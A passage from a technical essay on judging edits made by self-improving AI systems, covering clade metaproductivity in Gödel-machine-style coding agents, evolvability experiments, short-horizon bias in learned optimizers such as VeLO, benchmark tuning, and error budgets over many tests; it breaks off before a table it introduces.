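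Even when the algorithm works as designed, it shows only that reward came faster after an edit, not that the edit caused the increase. Suppose a learner earns 1 unit per step until time 60, when it makes an edit that lowers the rate to 0.9. At time 70, it makes another edit that raises the rate to 3. By time 100, the total reward is 159. The average rate is 3 since time 70, about 2.5 since time 60, and about 1.6 over the learner's lifetime. The algorithm keeps both edits because it credits the first with nearly everything the second achieved. A swap experiment that included or left out each edit separately would reveal that the first edit was harmful.

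### Clade metaproductivity

The success-story algorithm follows a single version through time. Systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine keep an archive of many versions, so one edit can have several lines of descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges edits in such an archive by their consequences. At each step, the system either has an agent write a modified child or tests an existing agent on one more task.

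Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade. The clade metaproductivity of an agent a is the expected score of the best agent its clade will contain when the search ends:

CMP_π(T, a) = E[max U(a′)], with the maximum over all agents a′ in a's clade in the final tree.

Here T is the current tree, U(a′) is the true success rate of agent a′ across the tasks, and π is the search policy, the rules for choosing which agents to modify and test. The formula assumes that the search ends by picking the best agent. Wang and colleagues also give a more general version that allows for an imperfect final choice.

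Nobody can know this value while the search is still running, so the system estimates it by pooling test results from the agent and its descendants:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in the clade / all tests taken in the clade.

Consider two agents, A and B, whose clades have each taken 150 tests.

| | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 50 (0.60) | 20 of 100 (0.20) | 50 of 150 (0.33) |
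| B | 22 of 50 (0.44) | 70 of 100 (0.70) | 92 of 150 (0.61) |

A rule based only on an agent's own score would modify A next. The pooled estimate is higher for B, whose descendants have done far better. Wang and colleagues use the term "metaproductivity-performance mismatch" for this kind of disagreement between an agent's score and its capacity for later improvement.

The system chooses an agent by Thompson sampling, which makes a random draw for each agent and picks the highest, so the agent with the highest estimate is not always chosen. Each draw comes from a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that centres near the pooled pass rate and narrows as results accumulate. Its parameters are τ(1 + passes) and τ(1 + failures), where τ starts at 1 and rises as the budget runs out, making the choices less random. With 150 tests in each clade, A would almost never beat B. With only 15 tests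 each, and 5 passes in A's clade to 9 in B's, A would win about 8 percent of the draws at the start of a run, so an agent with a poor early record still gets some chances.

The definition is based on the best descendant, but the estimate is an average over all of them, and the two can differ greatly. If ten descendants take ten tests each, and nine are broken and pass none while the tenth passes eight, the pooled rate is 0.08, although the clade contains an agent that scores 0.8. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces this problem by using Thompson sampling on each agent's own record to decide which agent to test next, so good agents are tested more often. If the working descendant took 55 tests and passed 44, while the nine broken ones took five each, the pooled rate would be 0.44, which is much closer to 0.8 but still well below it.

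### How well the pooled estimate predicts later success

Wang and colleagues compared the pooled estimate with the scores that two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), use to choose parents. SICA always modifies the best-scoring agent found so far. They tested on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a subset of Polyglot of about the same size.

After the searches finished, the researchers set each agent's target value to the highest pass rate that any of its descendants had achieved. They measured how strongly each system's estimates correlated with these targets. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction along a straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. The weighted figures give more influence to estimates based on more tests.

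| Estimate | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled clade results | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine's score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| SICA's score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |

The pooled estimate includes the results of the descendant that sets the target, so comparing the two directly would have been circular. Wang and colleagues therefore left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant. Suppose B has three children, and its best descendant comes from the second. The target is that descendant's pass rate, and the prediction uses only the results from the first and third branches. This comparison measures whether an agent whose other branches did well also tends to have a very good best descendant.

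This removes the direct overlap but probably not all of the built-in correlation. By definition, no agent in the other branches can have a higher pass rate than the best descendant, so even if scores were pure chance, a clade with a low maximum would tend to have a low average in its other branches. Randomly reassigning the scores within each tree and recomputing the correlation would show how much of the 0.778 comes from this effect.

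Random error may also explain some of the mismatch. An agent's own score can come from only a few tests, and noise in a predictor weakens its correlations. If the true pass rate is near one half, the typical error is about 13 percentage points with 15 tests and about 4 with 150. The pooled estimate could therefore predict better partly because it uses more data, even if an agent's true score predicted its future well. The unweighted SWE-bench figures also call for caution, since the pooled estimate leads SICA's score by only 0.512 to 0.444.

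The correlations also use the finished tree. During a search, an agent has few descendants at first, and a new agent has none, so its pooled estimate is its own score. The method therefore adds no information about a new edit when the system first has to decide whether to build on it. It can only redirect effort later, towards branches that have begun to do well.

### What the better estimate gained

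Wang and colleagues then ran each system with a limit of 800 task evaluations. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the initial agent scored 40 percent, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent 53.3 percent and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent 56.7 percent. The two best agents solved 32 and 34 tasks, a difference that could easily be luck. On Polyglot they scored 27.1 and 30.5 percent, again a gap of about two tasks.

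The savings in computing time were larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385. But the two systems differ in more than how they assign credit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can also stop testing a weak agent after a few failures, and it runs many modifications and tests in parallel without making them wait for one another. Either feature could save time even if the system chose parents by their own scores rather than their descendants'.

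A longer search used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 evaluations, and raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 40.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for the initial agent, a difference of about 11 tasks. This is reasonable evidence that the search produced a better coding agent, but showing that crediting descendants was the reason would take a matching run that changed only the rule for choosing parents.

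### A theorem about perfect foresight

The case for clade metaproductivity also rests on a theorem about the original Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues is that a system with access to the true clade metaproductivity of every agent could implement a Gödel machine, provided that four assumptions hold:

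- Only the final agent's score matters, so nothing earned along the way counts.
- Trials are repeatable, which means that an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it runs or what happened before.
- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

The proof also assumes that the machine knows the utility function fully and that the budget is finite and known.

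In this simplified setting, the machine must choose whether to continue from the current agent or its newly written child, and it can never return to an earlier ancestor. If it continues from the child, its final agent must be the child or one of the child's descendants. The expected final score after choosing the child is therefore the child's clade metaproductivity, and the same reasoning applies to the current agent. Continuing from the agent with the higher value, and keeping the current agent when the values are equal, is the best decision available.

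These assumptions remove much of what made the original problem hard. As Wang and colleagues explain, the original Gödel machine has a single life with no repeatable trials, and searching for proofs takes time it could have used to collect reward. The success-story algorithm works under those harsher conditions, but its guarantee covers only the past.

The theorem also concerns the true value of clade metaproductivity, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine has only the pooled estimate. The theorem doesn't limit the estimate's error or the harm that error could do. It gives a good reason to estimate clade metaproductivity, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular estimate is good enough to decide whether to keep an edit.

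### The search policy and borrowed ideas

An agent's descendants also depend on the process that produced them. The subscript π in the definition of clade metaproductivity marks this dependence on the search policy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, show how large the effect can be. They kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's clade rule for choosing parents but changed the evidence an agent sees when it writes an edit. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the agent sees one failed attempt at one task. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, it can also see attempts at two different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task.

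The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine started from the same agent, and each had a budget of 200 evaluations and 24 modifications. On the Polyglot subset, the starting agent scored 50.8 percent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent scored 77.9 percent, and the Mendel Gödel Machine's best agent scored 93.2 percent. On the SWE-bench subset, the two machines' best agents scored 73.3 and 78.3 percent, a difference of three tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Still, an evaluator who had seen only the Huxley-Gödel Machine's Polyglot run might have concluded that the starting agent's descendants could not score much above 78 percent.

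Letting agents learn from one another also makes credit harder to assign. When the Mendel Gödel Machine improves one agent by studying another, it records the child as a descendant of only the agent it edited. Suppose agent C solves a problem, and agent D copies C's method into its own code. C's clade gets no credit for the later successes, which all count toward D's, because the family tree tracks only inherited code. An evaluator could record every agent whose results an edit used, but would then need a rule for dividing the credit among them.

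Descendants can also score well by specialising in the tasks used to test them, and counting more descendants doesn't solve this problem if they all take the same tests. Liu and colleagues took the agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine had produced on Polyglot and tested it on two other programming benchmarks. The starting agent scored 16.7 and 41.7 percent on these, and the new agent scored 13.3 and 43.3 percent. Its 27-point gain on Polyglot therefore brought almost no gain elsewhere. The Mendel Gödel Machine's agent did better, scoring 26.7 and 55.0 percent on the same two benchmarks.

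### Separating luck from potential

A line of descendants may do well just because one of them happened to make an excellent edit. When one line of organisms displaces another, biologists also ask whether it was luck, and they can sometimes find out by running evolution again.

In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) studied frozen bacteria from generation 500 of a long-running experiment. They compared bacteria whose descendants later took over the population with bacteria whose descendants died out. At generation 500, the eventual winners were 6.3 percent less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed the same, the eventual winners would have gone extinct within about 350 generations.

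The researchers picked two clones of each type and started ten new populations from each clone. After 883 generations, the descendants of the eventual winners were on average about 2.1 percent fitter than those of the eventual losers. The winners had greater evolvability, meaning a greater capacity to produce better-adapted descendants, so their original victory was probably not just luck. However, not every descendant of a winner was fitter than every descendant of a loser.

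Woods and colleagues also traced part of the cause to a mutation in the losers that took away the benefit of later changes to a gene called *spoT*. Such changes appeared in 6 of the 20 populations replayed from the winners and in none of the 20 from the losers. Similarly, a software edit could speed up a program in a way that makes a later, more valuable redesign impossible.

The same experiment is possible with software. An evaluator could freeze the system just before and just after an edit, then grow several separate trees from each version with the same policy and budget. Unlike with improvement@k, the improver could change along the way. If the trees with the edit usually reached higher scores, luck would be an unlikely explanation. Replays would also show that the edit at time 60 in the earlier example was harmful, because the trees without it could make the later improvement too. However,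 replays take a lot of computation. Judging a single edit with five trees per version and 800 evaluations per tree would take 8,000 evaluations.

### Selecting for evolvability

The bacteria in that experiment became more evolvable as a by-product of ordinary competition. Barnett, Meister and Rainey selected for evolvability directly in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025). They required lineages of another bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, to switch back and forth between two forms by mutation. A lineage that failed to produce the required form in time went extinct, and a surviving lineage replaced it. A lineage could therefore last only if its descendants kept adapting.

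In one of four sets of lineages, a short DNA sequence evolved that mutated about 10,000 times faster than before, and its mutations switched the bacteria between the two forms. As this mechanism spread, extinctions fell from 26 to 10 percent per switch. Selection on descendants can therefore build a better way of producing useful changes, which is what a designer would want from second-order edits. Barnett and colleagues also found that bacteria with this sequence coped better when the timing of the switches changed.

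The other three sets show how uncertain the method is. Two evolved a mutation rate more than 300 times higher across the whole genome, a much cruder solution, and one suffered a mass extinction at its 48th switch. Even the successful mechanism was specialised for a recurring challenge. Similarly, an improver selected for its descendants' success on coding benchmarks may become very good at producing the kinds of edit those benchmarks reward.

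Current performance and evolvability often go together. In *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* (2025), short-term fitness largely predicted which strains did well in the long run. Zheng et al. (2020) found mutations that raised both fitness and evolvability. An edit's immediate score is therefore worth using, especially before the edit has descendants. Evidence from descendants matters most for edits that lower the score slightly but change how the system makes later edits.

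### When the tasks or the checker change

A change in the tasks can also raise or lower the credit an edit receives. In the first worked example, the algorithm undid the edit at time 70 because the reward rate fell from 1.67 to 1.33. If the tasks became harder at that moment, and the old version would have earned only 1.0 per step, then the edit was an improvement and undoing it was a mistake. If the tasks had become easier, a useless edit could have survived. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm makes little sense where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does. Running a frozen copy of the old version on the same tasks over the same period would provide a reward rate to compare with the edited version's.

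Resetting the tests before each trial removes much of this problem for coding agents, but scheduling can bring some of it back. Wang and colleagues found that when many tests run in parallel, easy tasks usually finish sooner than hard ones, so agents with only a few results looked better than they were. Many passed their first ten tests before their pass rates fell, and it took about 50 tests for the bias to almost disappear. Under the system's rule for adding agents, 800 evaluations allow about 55 agents, or roughly 15 tests each. A branch full of new agents could therefore look promising mainly because its hard tests had not finished.

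The checker has to stay fixed too. If a lenient reviewer graded an agent's early descendants and a strict one graded the later ones, their pooled pass rate would mix two measures. When the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which uses the same clade estimate, replaces a reviewer, it erases every result that depended on that reviewer and recalculates the totals for each clade. Iacob and colleagues apply the Huxley-Gödel Machine's analysis only within the periods between replacements. A system that often changes its checker therefore repeatedly loses some of the results it needs to judge its other edits.

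## Choosing the horizon, tasks and scale: lessons from learned optimizers

An evaluator using either swap experiments or records of descendants must still decide how long a trial should run, on which tasks and at what scale. Researchers who build learned optimizers have measured in unusual detail how these choices can change an evaluation's conclusion.

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program measures the network's loss (its error on a batch of examples) and computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient g into a change in the weights w. The simplest rule is w ← w − αg, where the learning rate α sets the size of the step. Adam, a widely used hand-designed optimizer, also scales each weight's step using that weight's recent gradients.

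A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small neural network U, which has weights θ of its own:

w ← w − U(g, …; θ).

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes how meta-training finds good values for θ, the optimizer's parameters. The researchers use the optimizer to train a model, measure how well training went, adjust θ and repeat. Updates to the model's weights are first-order changes, and updates to θ are second-order. The only way to see the effect of a new θ is to train something with it, so each candidate needs at least part of a training run, and often a whole one.

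### Why short trials favour small steps

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that short trials systematically favour learning rates that are too small for long runs. They derived this on a noisy quadratic, a bowl-shaped loss whose gradient contains random error. A bowl with only two weights is enough to see the effect:

L(x, y) = ½(x² + 0.01y²).

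The bowl is steep along x and shallow along y. Let training start at x = 1 and y = 10, so that each direction contributes 0.5 to the loss. The measured gradient along x is x plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the gradient along y is exactly 0.01y. One step then gives

x ← (1 − α)x − α · noise, and y ← (1 − 0.01α)y.

Squaring the first equation and averaging over the noise gives the expected value of x²:

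E[x²] ← (1 − α)² E[x²] + α².

With a fixed α, this settles at α/(2 − α), which is 0.11 for α = 0.2 and 1 for α = 1. A large learning rate therefore keeps x jumping around the bottom of the bowl no matter how long training continues. But it also moves y faster, halving it in about 70 steps at α = 1, compared with about 350 at α = 0.2.

The table shows the expected loss for three learning rates. In the last column, every run ends with 20 extra steps at a rate of 0.1.

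| Learning rate | After 10 steps | After 200 steps | After 200 steps, then 20 at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

The ten-step trial ranks the three learning rates in the reverse order of the finished runs. Lowering the rate at the end removes most of the jumping along x within 20 steps, but it can't make up for slow progress along y, the shallow direction. After 200 steps, y still contributes 0.22 to the loss at a rate of 0.2, but only 0.01 at a rate of 1.0.

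Choosing the rate by looking only one step ahead does even worse. The rate would start at about 0.5, drop to 0.34, then 0.26, and keep falling to about 0.02. At that rate, halving y takes about 3,500 steps.

Wu and colleagues explain that the bias disappears if the gradient is exact, or if every direction has the same steepness and noise, because looking one step ahead is then optimal. Training a neural network usually involves both noise and directions that differ greatly. On a noisy quadratic with 1,000 directions, the researchers compared the one-step rule with a schedule optimised for the loss after 250 steps. The final loss was 63.86 with the one-step rule, 4.25 with the long-run schedule, and 42.19 with the best fixed learning rate and momentum.

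They then trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, choosing its learning-rate schedule by the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The schedule chosen at 100 steps did best at first, but by step 20,000 its training loss was more than a thousand times that of the schedule chosen at 20,000 steps. The gap in classification errors was smaller, though the network with the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained.

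Removing the noise from the trial did not solve the problem either. When Wu and colleagues used the same batch of examples for every step of a five-step trial, the search selected very large learning rates and training became unstable. They also warn against relying on a weak search to avoid the problem. If the short trial measures the wrong thing, a better search will find edits that do even worse in the long run.

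Population-based training has a similar weakness. It trains many networks at once and regularly replaces weak networks with altered copies of strong ones. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that this greedy process can lower performance later in training, whereas good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the run. The equivalent in a self-modifying agent might be an edit that stops it from attempting risky rewrites. Its next few versions would break less often, but it would never attempt larger redesigns.

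### What makes longer trials difficult

The first difficulty is that longer trials take more computation. If an optimizer needs 100,000 rounds of adjustment, with one trial per round, it will use 10 million training steps when each trial lasts 100 steps and 5 billion when each lasts 50,000.

Second, the signal becomes unstable. The usual way to measure how θ affects the final loss is to trace its influence back through every update, which multiplies together one factor per step. If each factor is 1.1, the product after 100 steps is about 14,000, and if each is 0.9, it is about 0.00003. Metz and colleagues instead used evolution strategies, a method that shifts θ slightly in random directions, reruns the training and compares the results. This smooths out the extremes, but in their version every comparison requires complete training runs.

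Persistent evolution strategies, a variant that takes less compute, splits each run into pieces of, say, 50 steps and adjusts θ after every piece. It keeps a running total of the earlier shifts, so that the adjustments still account for an early shift's effect on later pieces. Researchers also use curricula, which begin with short runs and lengthen them as the optimizer improves.

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, point out that these methods usually restart each run from a fresh model. Much of the budget therefore goes to early training, which the optimizer soon handles well. Their method, ELO, saves the model at the point of lowest loss and starts 80 percent of later runs from a saved point. On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because an untrained optimizer had to handle the hardest stretches of training before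 it could make reliable updates. So the researchers first trained it to imitate a hand-designed optimizer, then gradually gave it control.

This raised a vision model's accuracy on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark from 32.1 to 75.2 percent with a simple learned optimizer, and from 75.9 to 76.4 percent with a stronger one. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, reached 74.0 percent.

On language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, the stronger version beat Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer, but Muon won at 1.3 billion parameters. Scale is one explanation. Another may be that the two smaller tasks had helped to shape the method. The researchers had used the 30-million-parameter task to choose which optimizer to imitate, and the 124-million-parameter task to set how often runs restarted from a saved point.

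### VeLO: success near the training tasks and failure further away

VeLO was a much larger attempt to build a general-purpose learned optimizer. Metz and colleagues meta-trained it on a wide variety of small tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of compute, equivalent to running one of Google's AI chips for 4,000 months. Users only have to specify the number of training steps.

VeLO trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks, and more than four times faster on about half of them. A single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 settings of another optimizer, NAdamW, on more than 85 percent of the tasks. The researchers designed the test tasks by hand, but these tasks were similar to the ones used in meta-training.

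Its results were worse on tasks further from meta-training:

- Size: VeLO fell behind tuned optimizers on models above about 500 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it lost to an untuned optimizer.
- Length: Meta-training had covered runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a task about the properties of materials, VeLO did far better than the tuned optimizer up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more it did worse than the tuned optimizer, and worse than in its own shorter runs.
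- Type of task: Meta-training had included no reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In one such test, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

The researchers meta-trained VeLO on the final loss of each run, so it often lowered the loss sharply just before finishing. An evaluator judging it halfway through could have rejected it on tasks where it would have finished ahead. A complete shorter run is therefore a better test than a long run stopped partway.

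Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO on four larger tasks against five hand-designed optimizers with default settings. They found that the step count given to VeLO effectively needs tuning. When they gave it 75 percent of the true number, VeLO reached the training target on a click-prediction task but missed the target on a task about molecules. With the true number, the results were reversed.

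Rezk and colleagues conclude that VeLO does not train faster. Their scores, which run from 0 to 1, support this for training loss, where Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19. But on new data, under the same time limits, VeLO scored 0.71 and the best hand-designed optimizer 0.49. They suggest that VeLO benefited from fitting the training data less closely. That is plausible, but a user who cares about performance on new data would still have preferred VeLO on these tasks. Four tasks are too few to settle which optimizer is better in general.

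### Learning less and transferring further

Later work achieved wider transfer with a tiny fraction of the compute. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) meta-trained an optimizer in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. The optimizer then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, about a million times larger than the models in meta-training. It was stable in a run of 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any in meta-training, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On Atari games, it matched a well-tuned AdamW.

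Moudgil and colleagues' optimizer, Celo2, learns only how to shape each update, and the user sets the learning rate, which controls the step size. Their earlier optimizer, Celo, also learned the schedule of step sizes, and they blame this for its failure on large tasks. The quadratic example suggests that Celo failed because the best learning rate depends heavily on the length of the run, so a value learned in short trials is likely to be wrong for long ones. Leaving the learning rate to the user means more work for them, however. In these tests, Celo2 used the best of seven learning rates, while VeLO ran in its default mode without tuning.

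*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports transfer from even shorter trials. The researchers meta-trained an optimizer on runs of only 160 steps, which took 0.87 GPU-hours. Without retraining, it worked on language tasks and on a model with 85.1 million parameters, about 10,000 times larger than any in meta-training. On a vision model, it was more accurate than Adam. AdamW did best among the tuned hand-designed optimizers on that model, but tuning it took 17 runs and 7.52 GPU-hours. Short trials can therefore be enough for some learning processes, but the evidence came from testing the optimizer on much longer runs and larger models.

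### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

A learned optimizer is given the loss and learns only how to respond to its gradient. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL project went further and searched for the rule by which an agent learns from reward. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) conclude in *disco rl* that automated methods that scale with data and compute may lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms in future.

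*Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of an article in Nature, describes two discovered rules. The first, Disco57, beat earlier hand-designed rules on Atari games. It also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three benchmarks that weren't used to discover it. A second search, on a more varied set of environments, produced a stronger rule, Disco103.

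The results on the three new benchmarks matter more than the Atari score, because the search that discovered Disco57 used Atari games. The new results show that the search found a learning rule that works beyond those games. Comparing the two rules takes more care. Adding environments to the search broadens the evidence for the rule but leaves fewer for testing it, since an environment used in the search can't also count as new.

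### Speed-ups that shrink under fair comparison

A learning rule can also look good because researchers tuned its rival badly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers for pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model. Many published speed-ups over AdamW mostly disappeared once the researchers searched for good settings for every optimizer. The remaining advantage shrank as models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. Rankings often changed during training, so early comparisons could mislead.

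AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for training algorithms, is designed to prevent such errors by fixing the rules in advance. Each algorithm must train a set of models to a target score on the same hardware, and the benchmark measures the time this takes. Entrants can't change the models. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, also included randomly altered tasks to stand in for new problems.

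The benchmark accounts for tuning in two ways. Under external tuning, an entrant supplies one range of settings for all tasks, and the organisers sample settings from it. As *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) explains, they repeat this in five separate studies, take the best time from each and use the median. Under self-tuning, there is no outside search. Any time the algorithm spends trying settings counts towards its score, but its time limit is 1.5 times the external one in the current version.

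*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest self-tuning results for 13 entries on nine tasks. The winner, a version of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule, reached the target on only six tasks. The researchers also tried 100 settings of four algorithms on all nine tasks. The scores below divide the time limit by the time needed to reach the target, so higher is better. Some of those times are projections for runs that had not yet reached the target.

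| Algorithm | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.989 | 1.509 | 65.5% |
| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 | 47.0% |
| Single-worker DiLoCo | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% |

The best algorithm depends on how much tuning the user can do. Muon is clearly best if the user can tune it on every task, and NAdamW is slightly ahead if they can't. If the user can try only five or fewer random settings, DiLoCo has the highest expected score, because only 1 percent of its settings fail badly, compared with at least 70 percent for the others.

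The pass mark can also change the ranking. One version of Muon rose from sixth place to first when Kasimbeg and colleagues made the targets 12 percent easier. It had narrowly missed several of the original targets, which earned no credit.

The second-place entry shows how an evaluator could credit a good score to the feature an entry is named for, even when that feature had little effect. The entry was submitted as AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW and phases it in over a warm-up period. Its warm-up was set to 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000, so the added average never had much effect and the entry was essentially a well-tuned AdamW. It scored 0.519, while a version in which the average did take effect scored 0.246 and came twelfth.

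### Optimizers that train optimizers

A learned optimizer is a neural network, so another learned optimizer can train it, or it can train a copy of itself. This would test whether a better learning process is also better at producing learning processes. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) reports using a learned optimizer to train new ones from scratch and compares this to a compiler that compiles itself.

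*Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021) used no hand-designed optimizer. A group of randomly initialised learned optimizers trained themselves, slowly at first and then much faster as they improved. This is direct evidence of a feedback loop, but a random optimizer is a very low starting point, and the faster progress may have lasted only until the group became reasonably competent. Population-based training, which did not change, also chose which optimizers to copy. Freezing the optimizers partway through and letting them train new ones would show how much the later improvements added.

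Metz and colleagues tried the same idea with VeLO at several scales, comparing it with Adam in the same role. When the new optimizer had to handle only one small task, VeLO matched or beat Adam in most cases and diverged in one, meaning that training broke down. On a mixture of small tasks, VeLO matched Adam when training a simple optimizer. When training an optimizer with VeLO's own architecture, it diverged until the researchers used four times as many tasks per update, and even then it did worse than a well-tuned Adam.

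Finally, the researchers repeated VeLO's meta-training on a cluster of about 4,000 machines, this time using VeLO itself as the optimizer. The training quickly diverged. VeLO had beaten Adam on all 83 test tasks, but training its own replacement was too different from the tasks it had learned on. It could keep improving an optimizer of an older, simpler design, but the researchers concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach". Learned optimizers have since become more general and need much less compute, but Huang and colleagues still used AdamW to train theirs in 2026.

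### Networks that rewrite their own weights

Self-referential networks combine the optimizer and the model. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) introduces a network layer whose weights change themselves as inputs arrive. The weights produce both the layer's output and the numbers that determine how the weights change next. In principle, such a network can learn how to learn, then learn to do that better, and so on without end.

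*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which uses the same layer, explains that ordinary training sets only the layer's initial weights. These encode the first self-modification rule, and the layer makes every later change itself. Irie and colleagues tested the layer on recognising new categories from a few examples and on learning several games, and found it competitive with other designs. So the layer is useful, but competitive scores can't show whether its later self-modifications are better than its early ones.

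The layer's structure allows a frozen-improver control. One block of weights produces the output, and the others determine the changes and their size. A researcher could freeze the other blocks at their initial values, let only the output block change, and compare the result with the full system. If the full system did better, and the gap grew with longer input streams, that would be evidence that its self-modifications were improving.

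In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) also removed the outer training. Their networks change themselves, and a simple rule gives more computing time to the versions that perform better. They report that a network improved its own self-modifications while learning to choose between uncertain rewards and to solve classic control problems. These tasks are small, and the rule stays fixed. The rule also favours whatever works soonest, so it may have the same bias as Wu and colleagues' short trials.

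### Choosing trials for a changed improver

An evaluator should start from how the improver will be used. If it will make 500 edits to a large coding system, a trial of 10 edits to a small one is only a quick first check. The trials should cover three lengths, such as 20, 100 and 500 edits. Each should be a complete run in which the system is given its budget at the start, because a falling learning rate and VeLO's late drop in loss both make results from partway through a run misleading.

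The tasks should include some used to develop the edit, new ones of the same kind, and ones of a different kind. Nobody should use the last group to choose settings, as happened with the language tasks in the ELO experiments. The evaluator should report results for each group separately, since an average could hide a large loss on one kind of task.

Seeing a trend requires at least three system sizes. Combining these with three run lengths and three groups of tasks gives 27 combinations, which is often too many to run. A smaller plan starts with short runs of a small system on familiar tasks, then changes one factor at a time, for a total of seven combinations. An eighth, with the longest run, the least familiar tasks and the largest system, checks for problems that appear only when all three factors change together.

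The old and new improvers should get the same tuning budget in every trial. If their ranking changes when both get more tuning, the first result depended on the settings as well as on the improvers. The evaluator should then use the tuning budget that future users will have.

If the new improver leads at 20 and 100 edits but trails at 500, it may still be the right one for short jobs. But the reversal shows that short trials are a poor way to screen this kind of edit, so the evaluator should stop using them to reject similar edits.

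If an edit helps on some kinds of task and hurts on others, it is probably specialised. The evaluator can accept it for the tasks where it helps, as long as the system can identify them. If the edit's advantage shrinks as the system grows, it may vanish at full size, so the evaluator should test at that size before committing to a resource-intensive change.

If the trials show no reversal, that is reassuring only for the run lengths they covered. On the materials task, an evaluator whose longest trial was 100,000 steps would have seen VeLO win every time. The longest trial should therefore be at least as long as the longest planned run. If that isn't feasible, the evaluator can accept the edit for shorter runs and keep the old improver available for longer ones.

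## Deciding from noisy results over many edits

Even a trial of the right length on the right tasks gives a score that depends partly on luck, and a self-modifying system runs many such trials. If it tests 200 edits that have no real effect, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, about ten will pass. If it also tests ten real improvements and detects 80 percent of them, it accepts eight good edits and about ten useless ones, so more than half of the edits it keeps have no real effect.

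Many systems use a much looser rule and keep any edit that raises the score. An edit with no effect then passes almost half the time. Picking the top scorer is risky too. If 200 agents each have a 50 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the top score will typically be about 64 percent. Such mistakes matter more when the edit changes the improver, because a worse improver then writes all later edits.

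### Budgeting for errors

One remedy is to fix the total chance of error in advance and divide it among the tests. If the system will run exactly 200 tests, each can have one 200th of the total. If nobody knows how many tests there will be, the allowance can shrink as the tests go on. For test number i, let the chance of accepting a useless edit be at most

αᵢ = 6α / (π²i²).

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these allowances never total more than α, however long the system runs. The chance that at least one useless edit passes is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it is also at most α.

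The drawback is missed improvements. The table is for an improvement that an ordinary one-sided test with a 5 percent error rate would detect 80 percent of the time. Here α is also 5 percent.

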